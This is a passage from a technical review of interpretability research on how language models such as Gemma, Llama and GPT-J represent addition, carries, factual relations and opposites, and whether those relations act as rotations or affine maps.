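So Gemma has worked out both digits before it writes either. The hidden directions seem to hold the number the model is about to write, whether or not it comes from arithmetic. When the prompt just asks Gemma to repeat 43, the vectors in these directions have much the same layout as in arithmetic. Ministral-3-14B, which also writes numbers digit by digit, showed the same division of labour.

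This split may explain part of the 23%. Swaps in Gemma almost never worked without the nine readable directions, so swapping the most circular directions would fail whenever it moved too little of those nine. The test at layer 43 may reflect how Gemma writes an answer more than how it adds. The failed attempts to steer the circles at other layers are better evidence that Gemma relies on something other than the circles.

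### Carries in longer sums

The helix experiments and the ownership tests used sums whose answers fit in one token. In longer sums, a model that writes the answer from left to right has to account for carries from digits it has not yet written. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, add three ten-digit numbers.

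Take a shorter example, 123+392+136=651. To write the 6, the model needs the hundreds column, 1+3+1=5, and the carry. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Measured in hundreds, that makes 1.4+0.11=1.51, and the carry is the whole part, 1. Wen and colleagues call 1.51 the *carry potential*, $\Phi$. They propose that the model estimates it with some random error $\varepsilon$ and then rounds down:

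$$\hat c=\lfloor\Phi+\varepsilon\rfloor.$$

The model then gets the carry wrong only when the error $\varepsilon$ pushes the estimate past a whole number. The best fit to Qwen3-4B's mistakes gave $\varepsilon$ a standard deviation of 0.05. With a potential of 1.51, a mistake is practically impossible, but with 1.96 the estimate reaches 2 about 21% of the time. The measured error rate rose sharply near whole numbers and fell between them, and the formula explained 80% of its variation. The standard deviation rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and 0.25 with five. With five, even a potential of 1.5 leads to a mistake about 5% of the time. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

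The vectors are consistent with this account. In the last layer they form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write, and problems with a high carry potential lie closer to the next digit's cluster. The clusters for 9 and 0 are far apart, whereas a circle would make them neighbours. But the last layer mainly reflects the choice of token, so earlier layers could still use circles. For the same reason, one of the paper's causal experiments is weak evidence. Wen and colleagues pushed last-layer vectors from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5, and the output changed to 5, which would happen under almost any theory.

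Their correction experiment is more informative. One probe read the last digit of the column sum and another read the carry potential. Together, the probes determined a digit, which replaced Qwen's if the two digits differed. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6% when the method allowed for some error in the estimated carry potential, but only to 86.7% without that allowance. Most of the error in the version without the allowance came from the carry, since giving it the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while giving it the true column sum raised accuracy only to 90.5%.

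This resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the last digit and one for the rough size. Circles suit the column sum, where only the remainder matters. The carry depends on size, and a small error in size can change the answer. Most of GPT-J's mistakes also came from getting the size wrong, by 10.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found no clear link between accuracy and the number of carries in a sum. That fits the rounding account, in which a carry with a potential of 1.5 is unlikely to be rounded wrongly, but a potential of 0.98 can be mistakenly rounded up to a carry. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), on sums with exactly 15 close-call carries, some models failed as if each carry had the same independent chance of error, although several did better on the last one.

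### Tokenization and model size

Gemma and Llama split numbers into tokens differently, which is the most obvious explanation for the gap between 23% and 84%. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use a token for each digit, while newer versions of Llama have one for every number of up to three digits. To answer "52", Llama has to pick that number from a thousand in one step, whereas Gemma picks one of ten digits at a time. A few circles can encode all thousand numbers compactly. Nearly all the causal evidence for number circles comes from models like GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3, which store small numbers as single tokens.

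How a model splits numbers can affect its mistakes. Singh and Strouse describe sums in which the model split numbers into blocks of three digits from the left, so the blocks of the answer did not line up with those of the inputs. The mistakes always included the fourth digit, the first in the second block.

However, it's not clear that digit tokens should discourage circles. The networks that Fu and colleagues trained on addition learned clean remainders only when each token of the answer was a sum that wraps around. A single digit is also such a sum, wrapping around at 10, so by this reasoning Gemma should have good circles for digits. Perhaps it does and uses them in layers before 43, or perhaps it doesn't need them because there are only ten digit tokens.

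Model size is a weaker explanation. Fu and colleagues found that probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so large models still encode these remainders, although a probe can't show that they use them. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama all have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, yet the share of the effect that the shape kept on addition problems ranged from 32% to 70%.

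Gemma also differs from Llama in its training data, its ability to read images and its tuning to follow instructions, so comparing these two models cannot isolate the effect of tokenization. An experiment would isolate it by training two copies of a model on the same text with different number tokens, then swapping the most circular directions in each.

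## Arithmetic compared with other relations

Circular representations of numbers explain much of the arithmetic in some models and little in others. Arithmetic could still be the clearest case of a relation that a model implements as a structured operator, if such operators explain other relations less well. Researchers have also proposed operators that map France to Paris, "walk" to "walked" and "hot" to "cold".

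### An affine map for each kind of fact

Hernandez and colleagues looked for a simple stand-in for everything a model does between reading "France" and predicting "Paris". Call this whole computation $F$. It is highly nonlinear, but a smooth function is nearly linear close to any given point, so for a subject $s$ near an example $s_0$,

$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+W(s-s_0).$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entries are the rates at which each coordinate of the output changes with each coordinate of the subject's vector. Multiplying out gives the affine map $Ws+b$, with $b=F(s_0)-Ws_0$. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight examples. One averaged map often works for nearly every country, which is surprising because a map that is accurate near Japan's vector could easily be useless for Peru's.

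The averaged maps systematically changed the output too little. For capitals, GPT-J's output varied about four times as much between countries as $W$ predicted. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model have the same top token. Multiplying $W$ by 2.25 for every relation raised average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. With $W$ set to zero, so that every subject got the same answer, the average was 17%.

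For 48% of the 47 relations, the map agreed with GPT-J on most subjects. Agreement was about 93% for superlatives ("big" to "biggest"), 84% to 87% for capitals depending on the wording, 41% to 46% for people's occupations, and at most 6% for the chief executives of companies. Hernandez and colleagues scored only facts that GPT-J got right, so the failures can't be explained by the model not knowing the answers. Most of the relations with the lowest agreement have names of people or companies as answers, and the researchers suspect there are too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly.

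Some failures may come from using derivatives (the Jacobian) to estimate the maps. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) avoids derivatives. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output for a given input. For example, a neuron that turns 4 into 3 becomes multiplication by 0.75. The whole model then becomes a linear operator for that input. When averaged over three examples per relation, these operators matched Pythia 1B better than the Jacobian did on most relations tested. Both methods were close to guessing on the typical age of people in an occupation.

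The maps also do fairly well on the use test. The edits described earlier, which turn "trumpet" into "guitar", succeeded 81% of the time on average, and more often for relations with faithful maps. The model evidently relies on the directions that the map identifies. But $W$ summarizes many layers, so the edits don't show that any part of the model applies this matrix.

### What the maps extract

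In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's affine map for a country's capital had a faithfulness of 87.5%, compared with 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that the difference lies in the subjects' vectors. To test this, they measured what the model associates with each subject, using derivatives from neutral prompts such as "France is known for". The higher the model's real answer ranked among these associations, the more faithful the relation's affine map tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69.

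They also exchanged terms between maps. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for "capital of" gave the right capital 12 times. With its matrix term $Ws$ replaced by the one from "largest city of" and its constant $b$ kept, it still gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone gave none. Putting the matrix term from "capital of" into the "largest city of" map reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. So the matrix seems to bring out the cities that the model associates with a country, and the constant mostly determines which kind of city it picks. For this pair, the part specific to each relation is little more than a translation.

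*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proposes that a subject's vector contains each of its attributes as a linearly decodable part, so a relation only has to select one. The paper found such parts in five language models, mainly in the middle and late layers.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, studied all the maps together. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a network with fewer than a million parameters to generate a matrix for each relation from the model's embedding of that relation. The generated maps were more faithful than the originals, but the comparison favors them because the network was trained on the facts themselves, whereas each original map came from eight examples. For 34 of the 47 relations, the generated maps did at least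 as well on facts left out of training as always giving the relation's most common answer.

Christ and colleagues ran a more informative test by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and character traits worked about equally well on one another's subjects, with scores around 0.65. Maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, though neither worked well. When the researchers added relations that share a kind of answer, such as a country, the maps often worked for other relations in the same group but failed outside it. Some of the overlap was superficial. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "biggest" can begin with the same token as "big".

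They conclude that the maps extract properties, such as "the country connected with this", rather than particular relations. Most of the original 47 relations have little in common, and their maps mostly failed on one another's subjects, so each map is at least specific to a kind of answer. But a map that works for both "city in country" and "name's birthplace" is a weaker result than an operator specific to either relation.

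### Generating the map for a new amount

Christ and colleagues also made the only direct comparison of arithmetic with other relations using a single method. They withheld a quarter of the relations from training and then had the network generate maps for them. For facts and word relations, this worked only when the training set contained a very similar relation whose map the network could in effect reuse.

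The next experiment used 50 arithmetic relations, from "number plus 0" to "number plus 100" and from "number minus 1" to "number minus 100", with numbers up to 200. On the withheld relations, the generated maps gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. When random vectors replaced the relations' embeddings, the network still memorized its training examples but failed on new ones. The model's own vectors for phrases like "plus 7" must therefore contain the amount in a form the network can use.

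This result is especially relevant because each coordinate of the network's output is a weighted sum of products between a coordinate of the relation and a coordinate of the number. Adding angles requires such products, as seen in the small trained networks. The network also compresses each relation to ten coordinates, which is enough room for the nine of the generalized helix, but nobody has checked whether those ten coordinates form circles.

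The contrast should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, the arithmetic relations are close together, with "plus 7" between "plus 6" and "plus 8", and no factual relations were that close unless they were nearly the same. Second, the network learned from correct answers, not from GPT-J's computation, so the result shows that the vectors permit a regular family of operators, but not that GPT-J uses one.

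### Word pairs, opposites and negated sentences

Word-pair offsets are the oldest point of comparison with arithmetic. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) recount in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* that early word vectors seemed to represent relations such as singular to plural and capital to country as translations. In the same way, adding "walked" minus "walk" to the vector for "play" should give roughly "played". But no single translation can be exact for every verb, because the past tense of "cut" is "cut", and a translation that leaves one vector unchanged leaves them all unchanged.

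Translations also did worse than affine maps for every type of relation that Hernandez and colleagues tested. The test was hard for translations because the model encodes the input and the output differently. A matrix works much better for word forms. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia (2025) reached 90% faithfulness on word forms using the Jacobian without the constant term.

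Antonym heads are a more specific candidate mechanism for opposites. These attention heads turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south" through their OV matrices, much as successor heads turn Monday into Tuesday. The best antonym head in Pythia 1B picks the listed opposite for just over 60% of 108 common words, and some of its errors are reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". Similar heads appear in 11 of 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters.

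The largest eigenvalues of these heads' OV matrices are negative, with almost no imaginary part, which means that the matrices reverse certain directions. Two small tables show how this could produce opposites. The rows are the words that the head reads, "hot" and "cold", and the columns are the logits it gives to the same two words:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

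The first head only raises the score of the opposite word. Its eigenvalues are 1 for what the two words share and −1 for what separates them. The second head also lowers the score of the word it reads, which changes the corresponding eigenvalues to 0 and −2. Large negative eigenvalues without equally large positive ones therefore suggest that a head lowers the score of the word it reads, as one head in Pythia 2.8B does.

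The eigenvalue evidence for antonym heads has the same weakness as the evidence for successor heads, because the matrix also translates from the space the head reads to the space it writes. Random heads rarely show the same pattern, which strengthens the evidence, but an attempt to manipulate the reversed directions was inconclusive. In two of four models tested, removing the best antonym head impaired the prediction of opposites more than removing any other head did.

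Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, looked for rotations in models that turn a sentence into one vector of fixed length. To represent negation, they took pairs of sentences with and without it, rotated each pair so that the original sentence's vector landed on a fixed reference point, and averaged the shifts from there to the negated sentences. To predict the vector for the negation of a new sentence, they rotated the average shift back and applied it to the new sentence's vector. Across three models and seven languages, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors averaged 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for turning a statement into a conditional and 0.76 for making it more polite.

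This method gives each sentence its own rotation, so no single linear map represents "not". The paper also tested one fixed rotation for all sentences, which is what *rotation* has meant here so far. The fixed rotation scored 0.99 on pairs of English sentences that differ in grammar, but only 0.25 to 0.62 when transferred between languages. Adding an average shift without first aligning the sentences did about as well as the full method, so the evidence supports a fairly consistent shift more than a rotation. Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure, because a sentence and its negation are usually close already.

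Two negations should cancel, but applying a small negation shift twice moves the vector about twice as far in nearly the same direction. Freenor and Alvarez prove that the order of two different edits makes little difference when both are small. This follows from the geometry of a sphere and holds for any small shifts, so it isn't evidence about language.

### Relations that no rotation can express

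Some of these differences come from the relations themselves. A rotation preserves distances and can always be undone, so it never merges two different vectors. "Continent of" has to merge many vectors, because France and Spain must both map to Europe. In the relations Rohweder and colleagues studied, each continent is the answer for an average of 189 landmarks.

A model could still produce "Europe" for both France and Spain by rotating their vectors and then discarding the remaining difference between them in the unembedding. But the rotation alone would not represent the relation, because the merging happens in the unembedding.

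Researchers met the same problem in knowledge graph embedding, which stores facts by training a vector for each entity and an operator for each relation. The system in *RotatE* (2019) uses a set of rotations for each relation. Inverse relations get opposite angles, and the angles add when one relation follows another. A symmetric relation like "married to" needs angles of 0 or 180 degrees. *Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) points out a limit of this approach. The Louvre is inside Paris and Paris is inside France, so the Louvre is inside France. If an operator $g$ represents "inside", applying it twice must equal applying it once:

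$$g\,g=g.$$

If $g^2 = g$ and $g$ can be undone, then $g$ must be the identity, which changes nothing. Every relation of this kind would therefore get the same useless operator. RotatE still beat earlier systems on four large benchmarks, so exact operators evidently aren't necessary for ranking answers well.

Affine maps can merge entities, but relations in which both sides have several partners defeat them too. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, call a relation linear if two matrices, $L$ and $R$, send the two members of a pair to the same vector exactly when they are related. Suppose India is paired with Hindi and English, and Britain with English. Then

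$$L\,x_{\text{India}}=R\,x_{\text{Hindi}},\qquad L\,x_{\text{India}}=R\,x_{\text{English}}=L\,x_{\text{Britain}},$$

so Britain is also paired with Hindi. In their experiments, the error was large for relations such as part and whole, and zero for word forms such as the past tense. The zero is less impressive than it looks, since each of those relations had only 100 to 200 pairs or so and the two words' vectors together had at least 600 coordinates. Shuffled pairs would probably have fitted just as well.

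Addition avoids these problems because the operations "+$k$" form a *group*, which means that any two of them combine into a third, "+0" changes nothing, and "−$k$" undoes "+$k$". Once maps have been measured for all twelve amounts on the month circle, a researcher can check 144 combinations, each with a known answer. The relation "capital of" can't be checked this way, because it takes France to Paris, and Paris has no capital.

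Addition and subtraction have this advantage, but some other arithmetic operations don't. For example, dividing by 5 and rounding down maps 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 all to 3, just as "continent of" maps many countries to one continent. This operation was also one of the tasks on which Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than nine principal components.

### The candidates side by side

The next table gives the results of the four tests for the main candidates. "No amount" means the relation does not belong to a family indexed by a number, so the regularity test does not apply.

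| Candidate | Coverage | Composition | Regularity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices trained on the number problem | Yes, for new combinations | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Adder neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | Good: sums, months, weekdays and hours | Not measured | Good on the prompts examined | Yes |
| Successor heads | Eight kinds of list, but 12.5% on Roman numerals | Not measured | Only "+1" | Partly |
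| Boundary heads | Good for widths from 40 to 150 | Not measured | Suggestive, from three heads | Partly: rotation itself not tested |
| Fitted "next number" map in Gemma | 65–70% on new numbers | Errors grow | Not measured | Weak: 9.5% |
| Rotation between text and images in Gemma, with scaling | Good on new problems | Good | No amount | Yes |
| Generated maps for "plus $k$" | All numbers seen in training | Not measured | Yes: 96% for new relations | Not measured |
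| Affine maps for facts | About half of 47 relations | Impossible as built | No amount | Good: 81% of edits |
| Word-pair offsets | Weaker than affine maps | Not measured | No amount | Not measured |
| Antonym heads | Just over 60% of 108 words | Not measured | No amount | Partly |
| Sentence rotations | Moderate | Double negation fails | No amount | Not measured |

Arithmetic is best suited to the composition test, but hardly anyone has run that test on an arithmetic operator in a pretrained model. The one clear attempt, with the "next number" map in Gemma, gave poor results. The best results for an operator inside a pretrained model come from a non-arithmetic one, the rotation that Juan and colleagues fitted between text and images. It passes every test that applies to it.

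### Two answers

The case for arithmetic as the clearest example has four premises:

1. Addition obeys exact laws, which determine what a correct family of operators must do.
2. Several models place numbers on a known shape, on which those laws become rotations and translations.
3. Interventions show that the models' answers depend on this shape and, in Llama-3.1-8B, on the neurons that combine two numbers.
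4. No other family of relations has evidence of all three kinds.

The first premise is certain, and the fourth seems true of the relations compared here. The second and third hold for Llama-3.1-8B but less clearly for other models, since circles contributed little in the tests on Gemma. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because neither the laws that numbers obey nor the shape of their vectors guarantees that the model's own maps compose.

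The case against also has four premises:

1. An operator acts on one entity, but in 36+59 both numbers are inputs, and no fixed "+59" has to exist anywhere in the model.
2. Neurons combine the numbers through products and other nonlinear steps, so the result is at best an approximate rotation.
3. Those neurons may be a loose collection of heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues argue.
4. For months, Llama adds in base 10 and converts the sum afterwards, so "six months after" does not act on the month circle.

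The first two premises are true but give the objection limited support. If the second number is fixed at 59, addition becomes a map from the first number to the sum, and that map can be structured even if the model builds it anew for each prompt. The products matter only if they distort the result, as in the Pizza algorithm.

The third premise is the most serious. If it is true, the map for "+59" could be accurate without having any regular connection to the map for "+60". The order among Llama's 28 addition neurons is evidence against this premise, but those neurons come from one layer of one model.

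The fourth premise is well supported, but it concerns the calendar more than addition. Adding 6 still acts on numbers and belongs to a group. Only the conversion to a month has to merge entities, because 2, 14 and 26 all become February. A rotation keeps distinct vectors distinct, so it cannot merge the vectors for these numbers, just as it cannot send both France and Spain to Europe.
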